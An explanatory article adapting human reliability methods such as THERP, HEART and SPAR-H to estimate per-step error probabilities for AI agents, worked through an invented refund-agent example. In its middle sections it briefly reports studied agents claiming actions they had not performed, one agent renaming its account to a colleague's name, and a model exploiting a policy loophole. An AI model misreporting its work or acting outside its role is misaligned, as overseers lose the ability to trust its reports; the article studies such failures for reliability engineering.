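# Estimating per-action error probabilities for AI agents with human reliability methods

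## What a per-action error probability is

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of engineering methods for working out which mistakes people can make in a job and how likely each one is. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces HRA to a 1962 symposium where Alan Swain presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain's group at Sandia Laboratories spent the rest of the 1960s collecting error data, mostly for nuclear weapons assembly. HRA was next applied to nuclear power, and a 2009 review listed 39 HRA methods.

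Most human reliability methods aim to estimate the probability that a person gets a single action wrong, such as by turning the wrong valve or skipping a line of a procedure. AI agents now carry out long jobs made of many small actions, and they get some of those actions wrong. Engineers don't yet know whether they can estimate the probability of each error in the same way. Researchers have drawn analogies to these methods and borrowed parts of them, but nobody has yet validated one on AI agents.

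### An agent and its steps

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing actions and reading their results. For example, when a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken, an agent that handles refunds reads the request, finds the order, checks the refund policy, issues the refund and records it on the customer's file. Each of these is a step, or action, which consists of one decision by the model and the execution of that decision. Execution usually happens through a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. A run is one complete attempt at the job.

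The model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its input text, executes its tool calls and returns the results. According to Anthropic's testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. An error probability therefore describes the model and harness together, and a new harness may change it even if the model stays the same. Some errors occur in the harness alone. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned 58 failed runs of one system and found 26 in which a content filter had crashed the coordinating agent and the harness had then output a final answer that no agent had produced.

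### Errors over opportunities

In the 1980 draft of their handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC, Swain and Guttmann define the human error probability (HEP) as a simple ratio:

HEP = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

Both counts depend on what the analyst treats as an error and as an opportunity for one. Suppose the shop has logs of 1,000 refund runs (the figures are invented). In 20 of them the agent opened the wrong order, and in 15 of those 20 it went back and opened the right one before paying anything. The error probability for finding the order is 0.02 if every wrong order counts and 0.005 if only the uncorrected ones do. If finding an order takes four tool calls and the analyst treats each call as an action, there are 20 errors in 4,000 opportunities, which also gives 0.005, but because the denominator is larger. The denominator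 also depends on the type of error. The agent can pay a refund that the policy forbids only when a customer asks for one. If 300 of the 1,000 requests fall outside the policy and the agent pays 12 of them, the error probability is 12 in 300, or 0.04.

Human reliability analysts have never agreed on how much of a task counts as one action. Boring and Joe (2014), in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis*, warn that different methods may not use the same unit of analysis. They cite a European benchmark exercise from the 1980s in which some teams split the same event into smaller parts than others did and estimated lower error probabilities. Those estimates were unrealistically low because the teams had not properly accounted for how the parts depended on each other.

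Agents add another difficulty because their runs have no fixed length. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company whose job was to ask a colleague where some code was stored. It renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 agent actions changed anything outside the agent, and both were wrong. An analyst could count this as two errors in 98 opportunities or two in two. Wang and colleagues also note that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so mistakes can increase the number of actions an analyst divides by.

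Deciding what counts as an error is also difficult. Swain and Guttmann define an error as an action outside the tolerances set by the system, without implying blame. Their classification covers an agent that omits the record, refunds the wrong amount, sends an email nobody asked for, pays before checking the policy, or pays too late, but it excludes deliberate harm. They also distinguish an error from its consequences. Spilling coffee in a control room is an error even if the coffee misses the control panel, and the NRC handbook treats such "no-cost" errors as warnings worth acting on. By that reasoning, a wrong click that the agent undoes still counts as a recovered error. However, as Boring and Joe explain, analysts building a risk model of a whole plant typically screen out errors that somebody recovers or that have no effect on the outcome.

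Recent studies of agents differ in similar ways over what counts as an error. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 runs and called a step an error if the agent committed to something rather than merely reading, the decision was wrong on the evidence available at that moment, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. A run can contain such an error and still succeed, because a later step may offset it. Under this definition, an agent that opens the wrong order makes an error only if it concludes that the order is the customer's. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which covers simulated retail and airline service as well as coding, annotators read only failed runs and look for the earliest step that directly caused the failure, so the data omit slips that the agent repaired in successful runs. Dividing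 the number of these labels by the number of steps would give the probability of a fatal error, which is useful but smaller than the probability of any error.

An agent can also make the correct call for a wrong reason. Suppose it misreads a 30-day refund window as 90 days and approves a refund on a ten-day-old order. The refund is correct even though the agent applied the wrong limit. *Annotrace* (2026) gives a real case in which a group of agents answered a quiz question correctly through a faulty intermediate step, so a score based on the final answer counts as a success. Such cases may be common. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested customer-service agents on simulated refunds, returns and bookings and found that 27 to 78 percent of the reported successes hid a violation, such as misstating the policy or claiming an action the agent had not performed. An AI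 model, GPT-5, did most of the judging, so these percentages include any mistakes it made. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

Annotators can disagree about mistakes even with a written definition. Rahman's annotators agreed fairly well on whether a run contained a mistake and on where it was (0.77 and 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was lower in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), where human and AI labellers looked for the first mistake in 47 failed coding runs. The model GPT-6.1 Sol answered "no mistake" once, the human annotator seven times and OpenAI's o3 thirteen times, though not every labeller covered every run. Error rates from two papers are therefore hard to compare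 without knowing who labelled the mistakes and what rule they used.

### Why risk analysts want the number

The need for per-action error probabilities comes from probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure probabilities of a system's parts into the probability of an accident. The analyst draws the sequence of events as a tree in which each node is a function that either succeeds or fails. Analysts can get the failure probability of a pump or a relay from engineering knowledge, but where an operator has to act, they also need a probability that the operator will fail, or they can't complete the calculation. Simon French of Manchester Business School describes how early human reliability analysis (HRA) treated people like any other component in the system. Boring gives the usual range of human error probabilities as 1 in 100,000 for highly reliable actions up to 1 for certain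 failure, with skilled actions around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

A shop that puts its refund agent between a fraud filter and a human approver has the same gap in its tree. The chance that a wrongful payment goes out is the chance that the agent makes it, times the chance that the filter then misses it, times the chance that the approver also misses it.

HRA methods differ a good deal in how they fill the gap, but in 2009 Boring, in *Human Reliability Analysis in Cognitive Engineering and System Design*, outlined a pattern that most of them follow. Applied to the refund job, again with invented numbers, it would run like this:

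1. List the steps and the ways each can go wrong.
2. Give each error a nominal probability, a generic value for that type of task. Looking up an order might get 0.01.
3. Multiply by performance shaping factors, which are conditions that raise or lower the rate. A confusing search tool with a factor of 3 brings 0.01 to 0.03.
4. Adjust for dependence, the effect of one error on the probability of another. An agent holding the wrong order will very probably refund the wrong amount, however good it normally is with amounts.
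5. Credit recovery. If the payment system rejects two thirds of the refunds that rest on a wrong order, 0.03 falls back to 0.01.
6. Combine the results in the tree with the failure probabilities of everything else.

### The independent-steps formula

The simplest way to combine steps is to multiply. If a job has N steps, all of them necessary, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, then

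P(success) = p^N

If each of five refund steps has a 0.99 chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.951. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to find the number of steps at which the chance of success drops to a level s, which is ln(s) ÷ ln(p), rounded up. For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, the value before rounding is 68.97, so the agent's chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. At p = 0.999 it takes 693 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold lengthens the feasible job about tenfold, which is why Sinha and colleagues argue that small gains in step accuracy can matter a lot. A shop that wants nine successes in ten can allow the p = 0.99 agent only ten steps. If steps differ in difficulty, each has its own error probability q, and the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_N).

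This assumes that errors are independent, so an error at one step doesn't change the chance of error at the next, and that there is no recovery, so any single error makes the run fail. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions, but their experiments show that step accuracy falls as a model's earlier mistakes accumulate in its context. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, and that agents still solved the task in 30.5 percent of the runs in which they had made a mistake.

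The rate to use in the formula is the hazard, the probability of failing at a given step when no earlier step has failed. Suppose that in 100 runs of a ten-step job, 90 are flawless and ten go wrong at step six and stay wrong to the end. Then 50 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, or 5 percent, and using that rate in the formula gives 0.95^10, a predicted success rate of about 60 percent, when 90 percent of runs succeeded. The hazard is the ten first errors divided by the 960 steps that began with no earlier error, or about 1.04 percent, and using it in the formula gives the correct 90 percent.

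Averages over tasks of unequal difficulty are misleading in a similar way. Cao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks four times, and GPT-5 succeeded in 79 percent of the attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, GPT-5 would have passed all four on 39 percent of tasks (0.79^4). It passed all four on 58 percent, presumably because its failures were concentrated on the hard tasks.

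### What a step rate could add to a success rate

The 79 percent is a task success rate, the usual measure in benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). It describes whole runs on one mix of tasks. If a retail job had five steps, 79 percent would fit an agent that gets each step right 95.4 percent of the time, or one that does four steps perfectly but gets the fifth, a policy check, wrong in 21 percent of cases. The shop would want to treat those two agents very differently.

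Step rates might also allow predictions about untested combinations of steps. Suppose the shop wants its agent to handle exchanges. It already has rates for reading a request, finding an order and checking the policy, so it would need new ones only for checking the stock and creating the replacement order. The prediction's accuracy depends on whether rates measured in one job carry over to another, which has to be measured.

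The more immediate use is in deciding where to put checks. Nuclear analysts also use HRA this way, and Boring describes it as a way to pinpoint weaknesses and rank the fixes. Suppose the five refund steps have error probabilities of 0.1, 1, 5, 0.5 and 1 percent, with the policy check at 5 percent. The run then succeeds 92.6 percent of the time. Halving the policy check's error probability raises that to 95.0 percent, about the same as eliminating errors in the other four steps.

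When an error occurs in a run also matters. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, annotated by an AI model, in which the error typically occurred 18 percent of the way through and became visible much later. In 72 percent of these runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* reports that the decisive step came a median of 28 percent of the way through the run. A reviewer who reads only the agent's closing message would find most of these errors after the payment, but checking the policy again just before the payment could still stop it.

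## THERP: dividing a job into actions

THERP is the oldest formal method of human reliability analysis, and most later methods follow its pattern of steps. Alan Swain designed it around people who follow known procedures, first in weapons plants and then in nuclear control rooms. Many AI agents have no fixed procedure, so engineers can reuse less of THERP for them.

### From weapons plants to control rooms

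Kelly and Boring's 2009 training course for the NRC, *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, traces Sandia's work on human error back to studies of aircraft weapons systems in the 1950s. Swain presented THERP at the 1962 symposium and published a monograph on it, *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, in 1963. His group kept its error data in the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank. According to Boring, Swain discussed nuclear applications with the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen in 1969, and by 1975 THERP was part of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), for which Swain and H. E. Guttmann did the human reliability analysis.

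*Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* (Hamza, 2024) describes WASH-1400 as the first full assessment of the risk from nuclear plants and says nuclear engineers heavily contested it. They thought a large break in the cooling system was the main danger, while WASH-1400 ranked small breaks higher because they are more likely. In 1979, a small break at Three Mile Island caused two thirds of a reactor core to melt after operators misdiagnosed the problem and throttled the emergency cooling pumps. A refined version of THERP then became central to the NRC's safety work.

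WASH-1400 only summarized its human error calculations, and readers struggled to see where the probabilities came from. Partly for that reason, Swain and Guttmann set out their models and data at length in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), a draft for comment. The final version followed in 1983, along with a companion report, Bell and Swain's *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*.

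### Where the error probabilities came from

The final handbook has 27 tables. Kelly and Boring say the data came from reactor control rooms, bomb building, chemical processing and expert estimation. In the draft, Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that little of it came from nuclear plants, and they call most of their probabilities "derived data". Some are extrapolated from other measurements, a few of which are only marginally related to the task, and the rest are their own judgement.

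Swain and Guttmann describe their models as hypotheses that still needed testing. In one model, an operator starting a shift is most likely to notice an out-of-range display during the first look around the panels, and the chance then drops and levels off. They used an exponential curve for this because it fitted reasonably well and made the arithmetic easy, although another curve might have fitted better.

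Each value in the tables has an error factor, which gives its uncertainty bounds. In Kelly and Boring's example, an action has a median error probability of 0.001 and an error factor of 5. Dividing and multiplying the median by 5 gives bounds of 0.0002 and 0.005, a 25-fold range. These are the 5th and 95th percentiles if the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). Swain and Guttmann expected inexperienced analysts' estimates to be less accurate than the stated bounds indicate, usually because they are too optimistic. They quote Rasmussen, who compared such a handbook to a surgery manual for a ship's captain, who can do a lot with it but will sometimes need a surgeon.

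Swain hoped that researchers would replace many of the numbers. Decades later he told Boring that he had always said the tables "were not written in stone", and that he was disappointed by how few of the numbers had changed.

### Building the event tree

After listing the actions and their possible errors (the task analysis), the analyst draws an event tree for the job, with a success branch and a failure branch for every action. Kelly and Boring describe how the analyst then calculates the probabilities. The analyst takes a nominal error probability and its error factor from the THERP table that best matches the action, then multiplies the nominal value by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the person's experience. The result is the basic error probability. (Later methods such as HEART and SPAR-H do much more with this step.) The analyst adjusts it for dependence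 on the previous action to get a conditional error probability, then adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in failure. Finally, the analyst varies the inputs within reason to see how much the total changes.

Kelly and Boring say that analysts often misapply THERP by picking one table value for a whole job without modelling the actions inside it.

Analysts add recovery to the tree as extra branches, which can change the result considerably, as an example from Swain and Guttmann shows. A technician checks the calibration of three setpoints, the values at which plant instruments respond. The technician has a 0.01 chance of setting up the test equipment wrongly, which would make the first setpoint look wrong and lead the technician to miscalibrate it while trying to correct it. The second setpoint would then look wrong too. Swain and Guttmann judged that nine technicians in ten would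 get suspicious at this point and recheck the equipment, while the tenth would go on to miscalibrate the second and third setpoints as well. The chance of miscalibrating all three is therefore 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.001. If the analyst had treated the three miscalibrations as independent errors with a probability of 0.01 each, the answer would have been one in a million.

In a more detailed version, half of the bad setups produce a large miscalibration, which is easier to notice. Only one technician in ten accepts the first large correction, and only one in a hundred of those accepts the second. The small miscalibrations contribute 0.0005 to the total and the large ones 0.000005, so the estimate falls by about half, though every number in this tree is a judgement.

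### Dependence between two errors

The setpoint example uses conditional probabilities that Swain and Guttmann estimated directly. They say it is best to calculate these probabilities from real data, and next best to judge them case by case. For analysts who can do neither with confidence, they offer five standard levels of dependence.

Suppose the refund agent calculates the amount to pay, then checks it before sending the payment. The chance of a wrong amount is 0.01. The check has a basic error probability of 0.05, meaning it misses one wrong amount in twenty when its errors are independent of the calculation's. Both probabilities are invented. In the formulas below, N is the basic error probability of the later action, and each formula gives that action's error probability when the earlier action has failed.

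| Level of dependence | Probability of the later error | Result for N = 0.05 | Wrong amount and missed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.0975 | 0.00098 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.186 | 0.0019 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.525 | 0.00525 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

In 100,000 refunds, the shop would send about 50 wrong payments if the two errors were independent, 186 at moderate dependence and 525 at high dependence.

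*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) rewrites all five formulas as a single equation, in which the conditional probability lies some fraction of the way from N to 1. The fraction is 5 percent for low dependence, 14.3 percent for moderate and 50 percent for high.

Once the first error has occurred, the later one has a probability of at least 1/20 under low dependence, 1/7 under moderate dependence and 1/2 under high dependence, however small N becomes. If the shop cuts the check's error probability from 0.05 to 0.005, the number of wrong payments falls tenfold under independence, but only from 525 to about 503 per 100,000 under high dependence. The shop would prevent far more wrong payments by making the check less dependent on the original calculation.

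Swain and Guttmann wanted a floor on joint probabilities because multiplying small numbers soon gives implausibly low results. They take three actions with error probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. If the errors are independent, the chance of all three is 1.5 in 100 million. With low dependence between the first two and high dependence between the last two, it is about 2.7 in 100,000, more than a thousand times greater. They advise analysts to recheck the dependence level whenever a joint probability is very low. Kelly and Boring's course has a stricter rule that, in first-pass estimates for operators responding to an accident, the joint probability of several errors should never go below 0.05.

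Dependence between errors can make a job more or less likely to fail. In the refund check, a wrong payment needs two errors, so dependence makes it more likely. When every action has to go right, one error spoils the job, so dependence makes failure less likely by concentrating the errors in fewer runs. THERP also has formulas for this case, which raise the chance of success after an earlier success. For three necessary actions with error probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, Swain and Guttmann calculate a failure probability of about 0.06 at low dependence and 0.036 at high dependence.

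The two sets of formulas are not fully consistent. For example, suppose two actions have basic error probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, with high dependence between them. The second action fails with probability 0.525 if the first failed and 0.025 if it succeeded, so its average error probability over all runs is 0.03, not the 0.05 the analyst started from. Swain and Guttmann knew that their model did not meet some statistical requirements and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem.

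### How analysts choose a level

Swain and Guttmann give guidelines for choosing a level of dependence, but no fixed rules. Dependence increases when two actions are close together in time or space, when they serve the same function, or when the people doing them have similar training and status. An analyst who is unsure which of two levels applies should choose the higher one.

They illustrate the levels of dependence with a person who fills in a tax return and then checks it. Someone who immediately repeats the sums in the same order is likely to repeat a mistake, so dependence is high. Adding the column upwards instead of downwards reduces dependence to low, but not to zero, because a badly written 3 can still look like an 8. By the next day the person has forgotten the arithmetic, so the second attempt is effectively independent. But someone who misunderstood an ambiguous instruction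 will probably misunderstand it again the next day, so dependence stays high or complete for that error.

The level of dependence can therefore vary with the type of error, even within the same action. In some control rooms, the operator opens a pair of valves with two adjacent switches. An operator who forgets one switch almost always forgets both, which is complete dependence. Dependence is lower for turning a switch the wrong way, especially if the two switches turn in opposite directions.

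By the same reasoning, if a refund agent repeats its own calculation with the first attempt still in its context, an analyst would assign high dependence. If the agent instead compares the payment with a total from the order system, low dependence might be reasonable for arithmetic errors. Neither check would help much if the agent had misread the refund policy and used the same reading both times.

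### How good are the five levels?

The fractions behind the levels came from trial and error. WASH-1400 called dependence "coupling" and calculated the middle levels with geometric means. Swain and Guttmann later tried spacing the levels evenly, at about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way from N to 1. They dropped this because the step from zero to low dependence was far too big. With two error probabilities of 0.01, it raised the joint probability from 0.0001 to 0.0025. A logarithmic scale gave joint probabilities that seemed too small. Swain and Guttmann settled on about 5, 15 and 50 percent because the results looked believable, and described these values as interim.

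More than forty years later, analysts still use them. Hamza finds versions of the same model in widely used later methods, including SPAR-H. Yang and Park say that the fractions never had a documented technical basis, and have started to estimate them from simulator experiments. If the earlier action failed in w trials and both actions failed in m of them, the degree of dependence in percent is

a = 100(m − wN) ÷ (w(1 − N))

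Yang and Park's data come from students starting up a simulated reactor, because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. Eight pairs of actions gave values from about 20 to 100 percent, all above THERP's moderate level. But each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. Because every pair had at least one double failure, the analysis was unlikely to detect weak dependence. Yang and Park call it preliminary, and the sample is too small to establish the right fractions.

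Their regression does support one of the old guidelines, since dependence was stronger when both actions used the same part of the display. More surprisingly, dependence was also stronger when the two actions needed different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest that a diagnosis and the action that follows it may be one continuous task.

### Applying THERP to an agent's log

Swain and Guttmann had to reconstruct what operators do from interviews, observation and the experimental literature. An agent's log already lists each tool call in order, with its inputs and result. Once the analyst defines an error, they can fairly easily fill in the branches of the tree and calculate the conditional probabilities from counts, as Swain and Guttmann would have preferred to do.

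The shop could also measure N without dependence, which Yang and Park could not. Every action in their experiment followed others, so they borrowed a value of 0.001 from SPAR-H for their formula. Testers at the shop can plant wrong amounts that the agent did not calculate itself and count how many its check misses. Suppose the check misses 20 of 400 planted errors, so N is 0.05, and 45 of 200 errors the agent made itself. Without dependence, it would be expected to miss 10 of those 200. The degree of dependence is then 100 × (45 − 10) ÷ (200 × 0.95), or about 18 percent, a little above THERP's moderate level. These counts are invented, and a real test would need planted errors that were as hard to spot as the agent's own.

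The values in THERP's tables don't apply to AI agents because they describe people reading meters and turning valves. The 1980 draft lists computer systems among the things its authors had not studied. The multipliers for stress and experience also have no obvious equivalent in an agent. An analyst would have to replace all of these numbers with measurements, but could keep the tree and perhaps the dependence formula.

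The order of the actions is a harder problem, because THERP assumes that the analyst knows the procedure in advance. For some agents, the harness fixes the sequence of the refund steps, and the tree needs little change. Other agents pick each action after seeing the result of the last. One run may search by email address and then by order number, while another asks the customer for more details or pays the refund before opening the policy. Ten possible tool calls at each of eight steps give 100 million sequences, which is too many to draw as a tree.

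An analyst could instead build the tree from results that every correct refund needs, such as the right order, the right amount and a single payment, whatever route the agent takes to reach them. This makes the tree manageable, but each branch covers several tool calls, including retries and repairs, and its error probability may change when the agent starts taking a different route. The tree also has to include wrong actions, such as paying twice. Boring notes that THERP concentrates on omissions, such as skipped steps, and that later methods deal better with wrong actions.

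Even a written procedure may not determine the order of the actions. Swain and Guttmann usually assume zero dependence between the steps of a written procedure if the operator is using it, but they call it a common mistake to assume that people always do what they are told. The shop can put its refund procedure in the agent's instructions, but it would have to check the logs to know how often the agent follows it.

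THERP also treats each action as depending only on the one immediately before it. Swain and Guttmann admitted that this isn't entirely valid, but thought their data were too rough to justify a finer model. The approximation is worse for an agent, because its earlier outputs usually stay in its context. If an agent opens the wrong order and then reads the policy correctly, the wrong order still affects the payment it works out next. A model that the NRC published in 2021 may be a better starting point, because analysts using it work out how the first failure changes the context of later actions.

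The guideline about similar people is useful when the shop considers a second agent as a checker. Two copies of the same model have the same training, so they may well misread the same sentence of the policy in the same way, even if the second copy never sees the first one's work. Until the shop has its own counts, Swain and Guttmann's advice would be to assume the higher of the plausible levels of dependence.

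## HEART and SPAR-H: adjusting for working conditions

A THERP analyst looks up a value for each small action and then adjusts it for stress and experience. HEART and SPAR-H have far fewer basic error probabilities and get most of their detail from working conditions, such as time pressure or poor instructions. This approach could suit AI agents because testers can easily rerun the same job with one condition changed.

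### HEART's task types and conditions

J. C. Williams developed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in the mid-1980s, and analysts in Britain still use it widely. The analyst starts by matching the job to one of a few generic task types, each with its own nominal error probability. The highest is 0.55, for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed with no real idea of the consequences. The lowest is 0.00002, for responding to a system command with help from an automated supervisory system. Type F, at 0.003, covers following procedures, with some checking, to return a system to its original state or shift it to a new one.

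Next, the analyst picks out the error-producing conditions that apply. Each has a maximum effect, which is the most it can multiply the error probability by. A shortage of time can multiply it by 11, but low morale only by 1.2. Conditions are rarely at their worst, so the analyst also judges what proportion of the maximum effect applies, from 0 to 1:

assessed effect = (maximum effect − 1) × assessed proportion + 1

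The error probability is the nominal value multiplied by each of the assessed effects. In a common teaching example, an inexperienced operator has to isolate a bypass route in a plant. The task requires the opposite of the operator's usual technique, and the operator doesn't realise how dangerous a mistake would be. Managers want to keep the plant running although it badly needs maintenance, and there are rumours that it will close. This is a type F task, so the nominal value is 0.003.

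| Condition | Maximum effect | Assessed proportion | Assessed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Opposite technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Misjudged risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

0.003 × 1.8 × 6.0 × 3.4 × 2.2 × 1.12 = 0.27

The conditions raise the error probability about ninetyfold, from 3 in 1,000 to more than one in four. The result depends heavily on the assessed proportions, which are expert judgements, and analysts often disagree about such ratings. Halving all five proportions lowers the estimate to 0.055, while setting them all to 1 raises it to 0.65. Outsiders can't fully check the maximum effects because nobody has released all of the data behind them.

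The formula can give an error probability above 1. For a routine, highly practised job with a nominal value of 0.02, the same five conditions would have given 1.8.

### SPAR-H's two nominal values and eight factors

The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method (SPAR-H) reduces the list of task types to two. The nominal error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis, which includes detecting a problem and deciding what to do, and 0.001 for action. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces both numbers to earlier work. The diagnosis value comes from a THERP table and applies to a control room crew with 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. The action value matches the WASH-1400 estimate for operating a switch by mistake and several THERP entries, such as the one for getting a step of a written procedure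 wrong.

The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier. In a step-by-step guide from the NRC, analysts then adjust the result for dependence, as in THERP, and check it against a minimum value.

Most of the multipliers also come from THERP. The first version of SPAR-H, in 1995, had six factors, and its developers used expert judgement to match the levels of four of them to THERP entries. They had no such entries for the other two, fitness for duty and crew dynamics. They gave an operator who was unfit for duty a deliberately cautious multiplier of 25 because there was little evidence. They gave poor crew dynamics a multiplier of 10 because they thought it was about as bad as poor training or missing procedures. The 1999 revision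 added multipliers below 1 for good conditions. HEART has no such multipliers, and Boring and Blackman say that the ones in SPAR-H have no direct link to THERP or to data.

Analysts normally apply SPAR-H to a whole task, such as diagnosing a leak. Herberger and Boring warn that its numbers don't necessarily apply to subtasks. For example, if an analyst splits one diagnosis into five steps and gives each an error probability of 0.01, the chance of at least one error rises to 0.049, assuming the errors are independent, although the job hasn't changed. An engineer who assigned a SPAR-H nominal value to each of an agent's tool calls would have the same problem, even if the value suited agents.

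### When several conditions are bad at once

Take the 1995 multipliers for an inexperienced, poorly trained operator (10) who has no procedures (10) and works with badly designed controls in an old plant (5). Their product, F, is 500. For a diagnosis, 0.01 × 500 gives an error probability of 5, which is impossible. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore applies a correction, in which NHEP is the nominal human error probability:

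corrected probability = NHEP × F ÷ [NHEP × (F − 1) + 1]

In this case it is 5 ÷ (0.01 × 499 + 1), or about 0.83.

The correction is equivalent to multiplying the odds of an error, rather than the probability, by F. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 500 gives odds of 500 to 99, which is a probability of 500 ÷ 599, or 0.83. The result cannot reach 1, and the correction hardly changes small estimates. With a starting probability of 0.01 and F = 5, the formula gives 0.048 instead of 0.05.

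Because SPAR-H applies its correction only when at least three factors are adverse, adding an adverse factor can lower the estimate. Two factors with multipliers of 10 each raise the error probability for a diagnosis from 0.01 to 1. If the operator is also under stress, with a multiplier of 2, the correction applies and the estimate falls to 0.67. Always applying the multipliers to the odds would avoid this.

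Overlap between factors is harder to deal with. A complicated fault leaves the crew less time and puts them under more stress, so an analyst who rates complexity, time and stress separately may count one difficulty three times. The 1995 version had a single factor for all three, which the 1999 revision split up. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*, a conference paper, says the correction reduces such double counting. But the formula uses only the product F, so it gives the same answer whether the factors overlap completely or not at all, and any double counting stays in the estimate. For an action with a nominal value of 0.001 and F = 25, the correction changes the estimate from 0.025 to 0.0244.

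Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the factors may not be independent and that their effects may not multiply. They call this an important question for further empirical study. Fifteen years later, Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, were still studying how the factors correlate.

### Would AI need its own factors?

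Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, consider a human operator who works with an AI system, such as one that supports decisions in a control room. They suggest that an analyst could account for the AI under an existing factor. SPAR-H's ergonomics factor already covers software, and the AI might also affect complexity or training. If people came to think of the AI as more like a person, it could even go under teamwork, though this still seemed like science fiction to them in 2024. But nobody set the existing multipliers with such systems in mind. They conclude that, if analysts keep using these methods, the ideal solution would be new task types and context factors made for AI.

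Skogstad and colleagues write about human reliability, and they say that a system with no human in the decision loop would leave no human actions to assess. The argument for new factors is even stronger when assessing the agent's own errors, because SPAR-H's numbers, like THERP's, describe people. Skogstad and colleagues also warn that an analysis of a system that keeps learning will soon be out of date. An agent whose model stays fixed between releases is easier to analyse, but each new model would have to be measured again.

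SPAR-H's two task types, diagnosis and action, are too broad for a refund agent. A newer method from the NRC, IDHEAS-ECA, divides human actions into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. These five categories could serve as provisional task types for the refund agent, which has to notice that a search returned an error, understand the policy, decide whether to pay, send a valid payment request and hand unusual cases to a person.

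### Twelve causes of human error and their agent counterparts

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It takes the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve common causes of human error, and pairs each one with a counterpart in agents built on generative AI. It draws these pairs by analogy and doesn't measure any of the effects. The last column below, which is not from the paper, suggests how the shop could test each counterpart on its refund agent.

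| Human cause | Agent counterpart | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of communication | The agent gets too little information, or its output is incomplete, wrong or unclear | Leave fields out of the order record |
| Lack of teamwork | The agent fits poorly with the other agents in the system | Split the job between two agents |
| Lack of assertiveness | The agent's output isn't relevant enough for whoever uses it next | Count the agent's warnings that the approver overlooks |
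| Complacency | The agent relies on its training when new information should change its answer | Change the refund window and see whether the agent uses the usual one |
| Fatigue | The decision needs more context than the agent can process | Lengthen the customer's history |
| Stress | Conditions change faster than the agent can respond | Change the order's status during the run |
| Lack of knowledge | The agent lacks the right reference material, or its knowledge is out of date | Withhold the refund policy |
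| Lack of resources | The agent has no access to the right tool | Remove the order search |
| Lack of awareness | The agent misses recent developments or subtleties because of its training cut-off | Use a product launched after the cut-off |
| Distraction | Something in the context draws the agent's attention away from its policies | Add irrelevant text to the request |
| Pressure | The agent puts speed ahead of reflection and accuracy | Limit how long the agent can reason |
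| Norms | Norms in the model conflict with the policy | Forbid something that shops usually allow |

Bellay and colleagues use the table to argue that engineers should consider the system around an agent as well as the model. When a person makes a mistake, an organisation can retrain or discipline that person, or it can change the system so that mistakes become rarer and do less damage. For agents, such changes include keeping the context short or restricting what a tool accepts.

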